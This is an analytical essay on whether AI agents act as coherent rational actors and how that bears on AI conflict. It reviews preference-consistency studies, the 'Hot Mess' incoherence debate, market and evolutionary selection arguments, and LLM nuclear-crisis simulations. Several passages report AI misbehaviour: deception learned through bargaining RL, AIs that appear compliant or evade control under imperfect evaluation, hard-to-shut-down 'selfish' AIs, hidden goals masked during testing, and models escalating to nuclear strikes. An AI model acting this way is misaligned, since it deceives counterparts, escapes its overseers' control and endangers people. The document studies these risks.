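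Models did better in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026), which covers choices between investments. A typical question asked them to choose between an expected return of 5% with a standard deviation of 10% and an expected return of 12% with a standard deviation of 20%. The twelve models' rankings were almost perfectly consistent. They rejected investments that were worse in every respect, and their choices changed smoothly as the numbers did. However, their choices depended on the order of the options, and adding a third investment that nobody should want changed how strongly they preferred one of the original two to the other.

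Buchanan and Foster conclude that models' rankings of options are fairly stable but the strength of their preferences is not, so the instability shows only when a model is close to indifferent. This matters for bargaining because an agent at the edge of its bargaining range is close to indifferent between settling and fighting. An AI that would get 51 from a settlement and 50 from a war might decide according to which option came first in the prompt. An offer well inside the range would make this less likely.

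All twelve models that Buchanan and Foster tested were risk-averse, to a degree that varied by developer. Risk aversion makes a war with an uncertain outcome less attractive, so it widens the bargaining range. Qwen3-4B was nearly risk-neutral in Tak and colleagues' tests, perhaps because it could reason before answering, while Buchanan and Foster's models had to answer immediately with a single letter. Buchanan and Foster also trained an open model to have a chosen level of risk aversion, and its choices closely matched that level. This is some evidence that building risk-averse AIs is feasible, at least for small financial questions.

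The models named in these studies date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, so the results may understate how consistent the strongest models of late 2026 are. But the ladder results give little reason to assume a more capable model will be more coherent.

### Whether models act on their preferences

A model that states consistent preferences might still not act on them. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models: DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. They first fitted utilities as Mazeika and colleagues had, in four domains. Three concerned saving lives (of people of various religions, people of various nationalities, and animals of various species), and the fourth concerned government policies. The utilities predicted held-out choices with a mean accuracy of 0.944, and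 at least 0.889 for every model in every domain.

Next, they asked the models to write essays, grant proposal abstracts, and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese to English. They told each model that its piece was entering a competition and that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the piece won. Each model did the same task for an outcome in the top third of its ranking and for one in the bottom third. A panel of three language models then picked the better piece without seeing which outcome each was for.

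The models did not do reliably better work for the outcomes they preferred, though they should have if they cared about those outcomes in the way their choices suggested. Over 8,400 comparisons, the piece written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, and the margin of error, from 48.7% to 53.6%, includes an even split. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect.

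This could have happened because the models were already doing their best or because the judges couldn't tell good work from bad. Zhou and Ackerman tested both explanations by changing other parts of the prompt. When they urged a model to try hard, its work beat its ordinary work 76.8% of the time. When they called the model a "world-class" writer or translator instead of a "skilled" one, its work won 61.2% of the time. These results show that the models could do better and that the judges could recognize better work.

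Models also did worse work when the sponsor promised to fund something harmful that developers typically train models to avoid. That work won only 40.5% of the time against work from a competition with no such prize. So models sometimes respond to what their success would bring about, but the finer ranking of outcomes that the forced choices had revealed didn't affect their work.

The result bears mainly on whether an AI has a single lasting goal. An AI optimizing for a long-term goal would work harder on a job that advanced it, and these models did not. However, the models may not have believed the sponsor was real, or their training may have taught them to do equally good work for any acceptable client, as a professional translator would. In either case, their preferences could still be real.

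The result also matters less for bargaining than for long projects. An AI deciding whether to accept 40% of a disputed resource is choosing between two options, which is more like the forced choices than like writing an essay. Zhou and Ackerman cite earlier work in which models' preferences carried over to the advice they gave about donations and to what they refused to do, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. It therefore seems quite possible for a model to favor its preferred outcome when someone asks it to decide, without working toward that outcome unprompted.

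### Errors across repeated attempts

Hägele and colleagues measured something different again. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, they asked whether models fail in the same way each time, as an AI pursuing the wrong goal might, or in scattered ways that look more like industrial accidents. They had each model attempt the same task many times, usually at least thirty, and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

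Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right answer, and variance measures how much its answers differ from one another. Suppose the right answer is 100. A model that always answers 90 has a bias of 10 and a variance of 0, so its mean squared error is 100. A model that answers 90 half the time and 110 the other half has a bias of 0 and a variance of 100, so its mean squared error is also 100. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence." It is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

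They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, on SWE-Bench's software problems, and on questions about a model's own attitudes, such as whether it wants to survive. In every setting, error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Harder problems take longer, so they also compared attempts at the same problem. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors varied much more. Longer reasoning may not be the cause, since a model may reason for longer when it is unsure.

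Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and somewhat less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance. The researchers infer that the networks learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to carry out a long series of steps reliably.

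The average of 32 answers from o4-mini had about one thirty-second of the variance of a single answer, as theory predicts. The researchers caution that averaging is often impractical for an agent acting in the world, because it can't undo an action and try again. But it would work for some decisions in a dispute. An AI with an hour to answer an offer could ask 32 copies of itself first, though it couldn't repeat an attack and average the results.

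The "Hot Mess" paper's measure of incoherence is a seriously flawed guide to danger because it reports what share of a model's error is inconsistent (the variance) and ignores how large the error is. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* gives the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. The model almost never goes wrong, but it scores as almost completely incoherent because nearly all of its error is variance. A broken model that gives the same wrong answer to every question scores as perfectly coherent. An AI capable of dominating humanity could therefore score as less coherent than people.

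A commenter on the critique added that varied behavior is sometimes the best strategy. In one equilibrium of the commitment race over 100 units, each agent locks in its demand a quarter of the time. An AI that played this equilibrium perfectly would act differently from one run to the next, and a test with only one right answer would count this variation as incoherence.

The critic also objected to how the paper presents the effect of size, since error-incoherence in Google's Gemma 3 models fell with size on four of five groups of questions and rose slightly only on the hardest. The experiment with trained networks is also weak evidence about goals, because the small networks missed the target through lack of ability and weren't aiming at anything else. An AI that hid a bad goal during testing would show very little bias, since it would be trying to give the right answers.

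Another commenter gave a limited defense of the paper, arguing that an AI with strong general abilities and the wrong goal should fail in the same way each time. For example, a game-playing agent that was supposed to collect a coin instead learned to run consistently to the right. If the failures of capable models are mostly scattered, this is some evidence that their abilities haven't generalized beyond their training in this way. The commenter still thought a fair summary would call the paper extremely weak evidence about much more capable AIs. That seems right, and the critic's point about hidden goals weakens the evidence further.

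One of the paper's authors replied that the word "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The author acknowledged that they hadn't studied how many errors a model makes or whether its errors within one attempt are related, and that some of their writing overstated what the results imply, especially for superintelligence. In their revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues describe an "inconsistent relationship" between intelligence and error-incoherence, and call their finding about long tasks the most robust.

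That finding bears on whether models act as long-horizon optimizers, because such an agent should reach roughly the same outcome on every run. It is almost no evidence about whether models satisfy the four axioms. A model could state perfectly consistent preferences and still make different coding mistakes on each attempt, or make the same mistake every time while preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

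The finding may also be out of date. Hägele and colleagues ran their tests in the summer of 2025, and models can now finish much longer tasks. Accumulated mistakes would prevent an agent from finishing a long task, so models must have become better at avoiding or correcting them. But error-incoherence could have risen or fallen since then, because it depends on the pattern of the remaining failures, not their number.

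## Whether competition leaves only rational agents

Competition might produce rational AIs even if greater capability does not. An AI that wastes money or misjudges other agents should lose customers and resources to AIs that don't, until only those that behave rationally are left. Economists have long used this selection argument to defend the assumption that firms and investors are rational.

Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that firms that maximize their returns, by whatever means, gain the resources to expand, while the rest lose theirs. Armen Alchian had made a weaker claim in 1950, that any firm that makes a profit survives, whatever its reasoning. On his account, a firm only has to beat its actual competitors, so it can succeed while performing poorly if they do worse. If every AI on sale misjudges its rivals in the same way, competition between them won't remove the error.

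Friedman's version of the argument also has exceptions. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) describes work by Dutta and Radner on firms whose owners want the highest expected income over time. These owners pay themselves everything above a certain reserve, so a long enough run of losses will bankrupt the firm. A firm that kept more of its earnings would last longer but give its owners less expected income. Inefficient firms can also drive out efficient ones, because prices shift as firms grow, and this changes which firm is most profitable.

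### Which traders survive

The clearest results concern traders with different beliefs. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. Ada knows this, while Ben thinks the coin is fair. In every round they both bet all their wealth in proportion to their beliefs, so Ada puts 60% on heads and 40% on tails, and Ben puts half on each. They then split the whole pot in proportion to how much each bet on the winning side.

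When the coin lands heads, Ada's wealth relative to Ben's grows by a factor of 0.6/0.5 = 1.2. When it lands tails, it shrinks by a factor of 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The average change in the logarithm of her relative wealth is therefore

0.6 × ln 1.2 + 0.4 × ln 0.8 ≈ 0.02 per round.

Over 100 rounds this adds up to about 2, so if they started equal, Ada will typically have about 7.5 times as much as Ben. But Ben will be ahead after 100 rounds if the coin has landed heads 55 times or fewer, which has a probability of about 18%. After 1,000 rounds, the probability that he is ahead is below one in a thousand.

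But competition can eliminate even an expected-utility maximizer with accurate beliefs. Suppose Cleo also knows the coin's true odds and wants to maximize her expected wealth. If a ticket that pays $1 on heads costs 55 cents, she bets everything on heads in every round. The chance that she has any money left after ten rounds is about 0.6%.

Ordinary risk-averse traders do better, because they never stake everything on one side. *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (Sandroni, 2000) shows that if some traders in a market have accurate beliefs and all the traders are equally patient, only those with accurate beliefs survive. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) extends the result to any economy with bounded total wealth and complete markets, where traders can buy a claim that pays out in any given circumstance. Ben thinks the coin cannot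 keep landing heads 60% of the time forever, so he sells Ada his wealth in all the futures where it does, including the one that happens.

In these markets, survival depends on patience as well as accuracy. Ben's mistake costs him about 2% per round relative to Ada. If Ada spent 3% of her wealth every round and Ben spent nothing, he would typically have 2.8 times as much as she did after 100 rounds. Ada might prefer to enjoy her money now, which isn't a mistake, so an agent can disappear from a market without being irrational.

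The market also doesn't select for any particular goal. Ada's wealth would grow at the same rate whether she was saving for hospitals or for missiles. Competition of this kind is therefore a reason to expect that surviving AIs will have accurate beliefs and accumulate resources, but it isn't evidence about what they will use the resources for.

The results are less reliable when markets are incomplete. In one of Blume and Easley's examples, irrationally optimistic traders bid up the price of an asset. Rational traders then see little point in saving, so they spend more now and eventually vanish from the market. Very large markets can also reward luck. In *Market selection in large economies*, Massari (2019) found that with a continuum of traders, lucky ones with false beliefs can beat skilled ones with true beliefs, although prices still end up efficient. As a simple illustration of luck,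 if 1,024 gamblers each bet everything on a different sequence of ten coin tosses, one of them will end up with all the money, whatever the coin's odds.

Incomplete markets are the relevant case for AI conflict. Nobody sells a contract that pays out if a particular AI backs down in a standoff over a power grid. An AI could get rich by predicting electricity prices while holding badly mistaken beliefs about its rivals, because its trades never test those beliefs.

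### How spite can pay

Competition can also select for what an agent wants, and sometimes it favors agents that want to harm others. Suppose two companies sell the same product and each lets an AI decide how much to make. The price is 12 minus the total amount they make, and production costs nothing. If both AIs care only about their own company's profit, each makes 4 units, the price is 4, and each company earns 16.

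Suppose one company switches to a spiteful AI, which counts a third of its rival's profit as a loss to itself, and the rival can see this. The spiteful AI makes 4.8 units. The selfish AI knows that its rival will produce more, so it does best by cutting back to 3.6. The spiteful AI's company earns 17.28 and the other earns 12.96.

The other company now has a reason to switch too. If both AIs are spiteful, each makes 4.5 units and each company earns 13.5, less than the 16 each earned at the start. But a company that went back to a selfish AI alone would earn only 12.96, so neither does. Both AIs maximize expected utility and predict each other correctly, yet both like the outcome less than the original one, even counting their spite.

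This is a case of a more general model that Possajennikov analyzed in *On Evolutionary Stability of Spiteful Preferences*. In that model, κ measures how much each side's activity helps or harms the other, and the stable weight on the other's payoff is κ/(2 − κ). Here κ is −1, which gives a weight of −1/3. If each side's activity helped the other, κ would be positive and selection would favor altruism instead of spite.

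The advantage also depends on the rival knowing about the spite. Possajennikov showed that only selfish preferences are stable if the players can't see each other's preferences. A hidden taste for harming the rival makes an AI produce too much without leading the rival to produce less. Learned agents are hard to interpret, which is a reason to doubt that spite would spread among present systems. But a record of past behavior could reveal an AI's spite without anyone inspecting its internals.

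DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton's *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* examines why competition would keep agents that maximize any utility function, spiteful or otherwise, when a fixed rule such as "always make 4 units" is simpler. In a single game, the fixed rule wins if complicated reasoning carries a penalty. Across many different games, an agent using fixed rules needs a separate one for each, and the penalty for these can exceed the penalty for working out the best action from one set of preferences. In the paper's simulations, a large enough penalty for separate rules led the population back to utility maximizers with altruistic or spiteful preferences. This seems to be one of the better selection arguments for coherence, since companies want AIs that can handle many kinds of task. However, the coherent agents it favors can be conflict-prone.

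### Stubborn bargainers

Inflexible bargainers can also thrive. In the commitment race over 100, locking in a demand for 60 yields more than waiting when fewer than a quarter of rivals lock in too. Now suppose that instead of choosing a strategy, some agents are stubborn and always demand 60, the others bargain flexibly, and whichever type does better multiplies.

Stubborn agents spread until they make up a quarter of the population. One dispute in sixteen then ends in a fight, as in the race's mixed equilibrium, although no agent needs to reason about anything. If flexible bargaining takes more thought, and this lowers a flexible agent's payoff by 1 per dispute, the stubborn share rises to 27.5% and about one dispute in thirteen ends in a fight.

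Abreu and Sethi (2003), in *Evolutionary stability in a reputational model of bargaining*, proved a similar result in a richer model, where players bargain over time and can build a reputation for not giving in. They showed that if rationality carries any penalty, however small, a stable population must include some inflexible bargainers. The model builds on Abreu and Gul (2000), who found in *Bargaining and Reputation* that the possibility of meeting inflexible players causes wasteful delay. That delay disappears as such players become extremely rare, but in Abreu and Sethi's model evolution keeps them in the population.

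How much the players lose to stubbornness is much less clear. According to the working-paper version of Abreu and Sethi's article, the stable outcomes range from immediate agreement to the loss of everything the players were bargaining over. The model therefore gives a good reason to expect some stubborn agents to survive competition, but it can't predict how often they will fight.

### Bad strategies that persist

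A strategy is strictly dominated if some other strategy does better no matter what the other players do. Avoiding such strategies is about the weakest requirement of rationality in game theory, so one might expect competition to remove at least these.

Suppose a large population plays rock-paper-scissors, in which a win scores 1 point and a loss takes away 2. Players occasionally switch to a strategy that is currently doing better than their own. Because a loss takes away more than a win adds, the population keeps cycling through the three options instead of settling on an even mix. Now suppose players can also choose a copy of scissors that always scores 0.1 less, so that scissors strictly dominates it.

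Suppose 60% of players choose paper, 20% rock, and 20% scissors or its copy. Rock players average −1, scissors players 0.2, and players of the copy 0.1. The copy is a big improvement on rock, so some rock players adopt it. By the time players of the copy might have noticed that scissors is better, the mix of strategies has changed, and scissors and the copy are both doing badly.

Hofbauer and Sandholm (2011), in *Survival of dominated strategies under evolutionary dynamics*, proved that under switching rules like this one, a strategy slightly worse than scissors can keep returning to more than a sixth of the population indefinitely. They also showed that any process that meets four mild conditions fails to remove dominated strategies in some games. One standard model of imitation, in which strategies grow in proportion to their success, does remove them. But Mertikopoulos and Viossat (2022),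 in *Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics*, found that dominated strategies can survive under other reasonable kinds of imitation, such as ones that favor rare strategies.

Dominated strategies survive only while the population keeps changing. If it settled, it would reach a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody plays them. Companies release new AI models every few months, and each release changes which bargaining tactics work, so a population of AI bargainers might take a long time to settle. An agent would avoid a strategy it recognized as dominated, but even a capable agent might not recognize one in a complicated dispute with many participants.

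### Who selects AI systems

Training selects for behavior that scores well within a single system, but which systems spread also depends on what happens outside training. Developers decide which models to release and which to build on, and buyers decide which products to keep. Rivals might one day influence the outcome more directly by seizing one another's computers. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* suggests that selection after release, in which developers and users replace agents that perform badly, could become more important.

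These selectors act at different speeds. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) treats one cycle of training and deployment as an AI generation and estimates that it lasts three months to a year. That gives 25 to 120 AI generations per human generation, which is fast by biological standards but may be too slow to correct rare mistakes.

Suppose a flaw makes a family of AI models lose a tenth of its users every generation, relative to an otherwise identical rival. It would lose half its users in about seven generations, or less than two years if a generation lasts three months. If the flaw instead mattered only in serious standoffs, and these occurred once every twenty generations, losing half would take about 130 generations, or 33 years. Competition should therefore remove the errors that an AI makes every day much faster than those that would start a war.

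Deliberate redesign could be faster than selection. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) compares pure selection, learning, and evolution that agents direct themselves. If agents learn quickly enough, learning adapts them faster than selection does, and agent-directed evolution is faster still. AIs that redesigned themselves might fix a flaw before it put them at a disadvantage, but only if they recognized it.

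### Whether selection makes AIs selfish

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition will tend to make the most influential AIs selfish. Natural selection needs only a varied population, some resemblance between generations, and traits that affect how widely each variant spreads. He expects AIs to meet these conditions, because companies will adapt many different models, build new ones from old ones, and copy whatever works.

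Hendrycks calls behavior "selfish" if it spreads an AI at the expense of others, whatever the AI intends. Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law, while another tells its AI not to get caught. The second AI has more options, so it will sometimes earn more, and other companies may copy it. An AI that a company can easily switch off is also more likely to disappear than one entangled in the company's daily work. Hendrycks warns that such arms races could produce AIs in perpetual conflict.

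This argument applies even if AIs aren't coherent, because a model that is hard to remove can spread without planning to, as weeds do. But the argument doesn't support the claim that competition makes agents more rational, since the traits that help an AI spread may not help it achieve anything it wants.

The main objection is that people control which AIs reproduce. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich compare AIs to dogs. Breeders have selected many dogs for obedience and low aggression, and people often kill dogs that attack them. This selection meets the conditions Hendrycks uses for natural selection, yet it produces something close to the opposite of selfishness. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks starts from a broad definition of natural selection that includes breeding, but draws his conclusions about selfishness from evolution in the wild.

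Breeders can also select for aggression, and Boudry and Friederich give fighting dogs as an example. They accept that armies may choose AIs for being lethal. They also agree with Hendrycks that AIs could become dangerous if they escaped human control, copied themselves and competed for resources.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further and argues that people select AIs for usefulness, which makes the AIs submissive rather than domineering. Hendrycks had already pointed out that an AI can spread by merely appearing useful. The argument also leaves out how an AI treats people other than its user. An AI that negotiates for a company can be submissive to the company and ruthless toward everyone else, and the company may prefer that.

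Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023) objected that Hendrycks offered no formal model, and especially none that included people's tendency to reproduce and recommend the AIs that please them. Lo and Zhao's model now includes something similar. In their model, each copy of an AI either helps humans, which reduces its own reproduction, or devotes everything to reproducing. Occasionally a shock hits all copies of a system at once, and people can choose to restore the copies that helped them.

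Suppose a shock happens in 2% of generations and helping uses 20% of an AI's resources. If people can perfectly identify the helpful copies, and the AIs can't restore themselves, selection favors a system that helps 10% of the time (2% divided by 20%). If the AIs can restore themselves a tenth as well as people can, that rate falls to about 0.2%. But if people also reward helpful copies in normal times by enough to replace the resources they use to help, selection favors helping all the time.

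This last case resembles an ordinary market, in which customers pay for AIs that serve them, so the model partly supports Boudry and Friederich. But their argument relies heavily on people being able to tell which AIs are really helping. Lo and Zhao find that if evaluation is imperfect, very strong penalties can favor AIs that appear to comply or that evade control.

### When selection favors conflict

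Those who select the AIs may not pay for all the damage from fights. In the example of stubborn bargainers, a fight leaves each side with 10, but suppose 20 of each side's loss falls on bystanders or taxpayers instead of the company that owns the AI. Each company then ends a fight with 30. Stubborn AIs spread until they make up half the population instead of a quarter, and one dispute in four ends in a fight instead of one in sixteen. Companies that choose their AIs sensibly can therefore produce a population that fights often. Making companies pay for the damage would reduce the fighting without making any AI more rational.

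The kind of competition matters too. *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026) reports simulations in which language-model agents had to compete to survive. Attacks made up 9–14% of their actions, even at moderate pressure. When all the agents survived but competed for mates, there were no attacks. The agents received no instructions about how to behave, so the difference probably reflects how models trained on human writing respond to each situation. The result is weaker evidence about what many generations of selection would produce.

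Competition between groups could make AIs cooperative within their own group and hostile to others. Konrad and Morath (2011), in *Evolutionarily stable in-group favoritism and out-group spite in intergroup conflict*, found that evolution can favor altruism toward one's own group combined with spite toward a rival group. Copies of one company's model might cooperate well with each other, and a developer who tested them only against each other would not learn how they treat other models.

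Competition supports accurate beliefs better than any other part of rationality, as long as the beliefs concern things that agents bet on or deal with often. It gives much less support to an AI's expectations about how a powerful rival will behave in their first serious standoff, since neither has faced one before. If the standoff destroys both AIs, there will be no later round in which a wiser one could replace them.

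## Whether imperfect rationality makes AI conflict more or less likely

Misjudging its chances in a fight can make an AI either more or less likely to end up in one. Suppose A and B dispute a resource worth 100, and a fight would cost each of them 10. A puts its chance of winning at 75%, so it expects 75 − 10 = 65 from fighting and won't settle for less. B thinks A's chance is only 50%, so B expects 50 − 10 = 40 from fighting and will let A have at most 60. No split satisfies both, so they fight.

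Errors in the other direction make peace easier. Suppose A puts its chance at 50%, while B thinks A's chance is 70%. A will now accept 40, and B, which expects only 30 − 10 = 20 from fighting, will let A have as much as 80. The bargaining range is 40 wide, twice what it would be if they agreed on the odds. In general,

width = 20 + 100 × (B's estimate of A's chance − A's own estimate)

The bargaining range depends on the gap between the two sides' estimates. If A's true chance of winning is 60% and both sides estimate it at 90%, A gets a better deal than its strength justifies, but the range is still 20 wide. Copies of one model that share a mistake about the balance of forces can therefore settle as easily as well-informed AIs. But if their shared mistake is to overrate themselves, their estimates move apart, which narrows the range.

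Errors that favor neither side can still cause fights. Suppose A's true chance of winning is 60%, and each AI's estimate of that chance is independently equally likely to be 15 points too high or 15 points too low. In a quarter of disputes, A's estimate is too high and B's is too low, so there is no deal both would accept and they fight. In another quarter, the errors are reversed and the range of acceptable deals grows to 50 points. This doesn't make up for the fights, because AIs with accurate beliefs would have had room for a deal every time.

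Pessimism helps when something else could prevent a deal, such as each side having to commit to a demand without seeing the other's. Suppose each AI assumes that the other shares its estimate. If both correctly put A's chance of winning at 60%, A might demand as much as 70 and B as much as 50, for a total of 120 when only 100 is available. In the pessimistic example, A would demand no more than 60 and B no more than 40, so even their largest demands would total only 100.

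### Optimism in language models

Language models seem to overrate themselves, at least in debates. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, ran 60 three-round policy debates among ten models. After each speech, every model privately estimated its chance of winning. The average estimate was 73% after the opening speeches, when neither side had seen the other's case, and 83% after the closing speeches. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides put their chances above 75%.

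Two AIs that each entered the dispute over 100 with 73% confidence would each hold out for at least 63, so they would fight. A simple correction helped a lot in the debates. When Prasad and Nguyen had models debate copies of themselves and told them that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, the average estimate started at 50% and rose only to 57%. At 57%, each AI would accept 47, which leaves room for a deal. But the correction requires that somebody know the odds and that both sides believe them.

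These models date from early 2025 or before, and they had nothing at stake. The rise in confidence may also be specific to debates, where neither side gets a clear sign that it is losing, whereas an AI losing a war would see its losses mount.

### Failings that raise the risk

An AI can also misread a rival's signals, and how often it does depends partly on how honest the signals are. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) reports that language models bargaining over text with private information became deceptive after reinforcement learning that rewarded them for their bargaining payoff. If this carries over to serious disputes, training AIs to bargain better could make misreading more common, because a rival that learned to distrust their bluffs would discount their honest warnings too.

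Acting hastily is dangerous when an AI can't undo its actions. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had two agents driven by the same model repeatedly choose between attacking and doing nothing. Any attack ended the game. An agent did best by attacking a peaceful rival, second best if neither attacked, third best if both attacked, and worst if it was attacked while doing nothing. When the agents didn't know how long the game would last and couldn't communicate, 52 of 80 games ended in war, and 51 of those wars began in the first period.

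GPT-5 often explained its attacks by saying that attacking "guarantees I avoid the worst payoff." An agent that reasons this way considers only the worst case, while an expected-utility maximizer would also consider how likely its rival was to attack. Excessive caution can therefore start a war, as overconfidence can. When Chupilkin let the agents exchange non-binding public messages, the share of games that ended in war fell from 65% to 42.5%.

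More careful reasoning sometimes made war more likely. In another version, the agents knew that the game would last exactly ten periods. An agent can then reason that both sides will attack in the tenth period, when there is no future left to protect, so it should attack in the ninth, and so on back to the first. All 80 of these games ended in war, including all 20 played by Anthropic's Sonnet, which had kept the peace in all 20 of its games with an unknown ending.

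Clifton warns that training can make agents spiteful if it rewards them for beating their opponents. If A has a 60% chance of winning a fight with B, fighting might leave A with 50 and B with 30 on average, while a settlement might give them 55 and 45. A does better with the settlement, but its lead over B is 20 after the fight and only 10 after the settlement. A tournament that scored only the lead would reward A for fighting. Developers may be able to avoid this by scoring agents on what they earn themselves.

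### Failings that lower the risk

An AI that sometimes carries out its threats can do more damage than one that always does or one that never does. In the earlier example of extortion, T demands 30 from V and threatens to do 50 in damage. If T always follows through, V pays and T does no damage. If T never follows through, there is no damage either. But if T follows through half the time and V knows this, V expects to lose 25 by refusing, less than the 30 demanded, so V refuses and suffers the damage half the time. T would do better not to make such a threat, but it might make one if it misjudges how likely V thinks it is to follow through.

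Training an AI to be averse to violence works like raising its cost of fighting, and how much this helps depends on how many AIs have the aversion. If a rival knows that every AI has it, or that none does, it can choose a demand its opponent will accept. If only some have it and the rival can't tell which, it faces the same gamble as A did in the earlier example of hidden information, when A demanded 90 and accepted a 40% risk of war. Developers who trained only some AIs to avoid violence could therefore cause fights that would not have happened if they had trained all or none.

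A norm of fair division helps prevent war if both sides hold the same norm and are about equally strong. Suppose two sides dispute a prize worth 100, and war costs each of them 10. When each has a 50% chance of winning, an equal split is in the middle of the bargaining range. If A has an 80% chance, it expects 70 from fighting. A purely self-interested B would accept as little as 10, but a B that insists on half ends up in a war it will probably lose.

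Readiness to concede prevents fights most directly, because an AI that accepts any offer never fights. But such an AI may lose almost everything, and a company would probably stop using it as a negotiator. Rivals used to easy concessions may also make demands that a firmer AI would reject.

### A simulated nuclear crisis

Researchers have begun to observe some of these failings in simulated crises. In 2024, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* reported that all five models tested showed some form of escalation, including arms races and, in rare cases, nuclear strikes. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a more elaborate simulation in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers.

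Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns. In every turn, each side forecast the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's cities, and the models saw only verbal descriptions of them. The side that escalated further gained territory, and a large enough lead ended the game. Nuclear-level actions carried a 5–15% risk of going further than intended, and only the side that had the accident knew about it.

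The models made 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that," and the rival de-escalated on the next turn after only 27% of them. Payne concludes that threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance. However, the other 73% include rivals that carried on as before, so the count doesn't show how often rivals escalated in response. Rivals de-escalated 25% of the time after nuclear-level actions, which include merely announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration.

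Payne also reports that high mutual credibility sped up conflict. When Claude played itself, both sides rated each other's signals as highly credible and escalated to nuclear weapons by turn 4, and the game ended by turn 7. But GPT-5.2 and its copy also had high mutual credibility, and their game ran for all 40 turns without either side going beyond nuclear signaling. Gemini and its copy had little credibility and reached the nuclear level on the first turn. Each pairing played only one game, each in a different scenario, so the results don't show that credibility made the difference. What the models were credibly committed to seems at least as important.

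No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, which ranged from a symbolic gesture of restraint to complete surrender. The mildest action they took, in about 7% of choices, was to return their forces to their pre-crisis positions. Payne finds this "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming."

The game's rules help explain this. Territory moved toward whichever side escalated further, so a concession lost at least as much ground as returning to the start line, and more if the rival pressed on. The scenarios also described terrible consequences for backing down. In the alliance scenario, for instance, a leader who looked weak would trigger "a cascade of defections." Apart from avoiding all-out nuclear war, no settlement in the game gave both sides more than fighting would, so the game shows very little about whether these models would reject a deal that was good for both.

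GPT-5.2's results show that the effect of restraint depends on the opponent. In games without a deadline, it rarely escalated far and underestimated its rivals' aggression. It lost all four of those games against other models, which noticed that its threats were usually empty. Restraint kept things calm only in the game against its own copy, which was also restrained.

The restraint also weakened under pressure. In scenarios with a deadline, GPT-5.2 won six of eight games and escalated to at least tactical nuclear use in every game. Twice, Gemini dismissed GPT-5.2's warnings as bluffs just before GPT-5.2 launched a devastating attack. Both times GPT-5.2 had chosen something short of all-out nuclear war, but an accident escalated its action to that level. Gemini made the only deliberate choice of all-out nuclear war. The deadline scenarios also described more desperate situations, such as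 an enemy about to strike first, so the deadline may not be the only cause of the change in GPT-5.2's behavior.

### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds et al., 2026) tests models on single decisions instead of long games. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation in a crisis and the rest about arms control, stopping other states' nuclear programs, and whether to build nuclear weapons. The researchers varied which country the model advised and, in the escalation scenarios, sometimes added sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and raised a nuclear strike as an option. Eight models answered each of the resulting 9,514 prompts five times, with the options in random order, giving about 380,000 answers.

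In the escalation scenarios, the models could recommend not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. The share of answers recommending either nuclear option ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 to 23% for GLM-4.7, and almost all of these were for threats. Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended it.

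This seems to contradict Payne, who found tactical nuclear use in 95% of games and concluded that the taboo on nuclear weapons hardly restrained the models. Part of the disagreement arises because Payne's 95% is a share of games, while the benchmark's rate is a share of choices. Payne's games averaged about 31 choices, so if each choice had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, nearly half the games would include at least one. Payne lists 28 choices at or above the level of tactical use, leaving out final turns. Even if both sides made such a choice on the last turn of every game, these would make up about 11% of all choices, which is still well above the benchmark's rate but much closer to it than 95%.

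The remaining gap may come from the format. In the benchmark, a model makes one recommendation and never sees a rival respond, so no cycle of retaliation can develop. Payne's players also had to win. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defense think tank RUSI, describes AI simulations with results closer to the benchmark's. Nuclear use in those simulations usually stayed limited, and the most common outcomes were stalemates, pauses or bargaining under severe damage, whereas 86% of Payne's games ended in a knockout.

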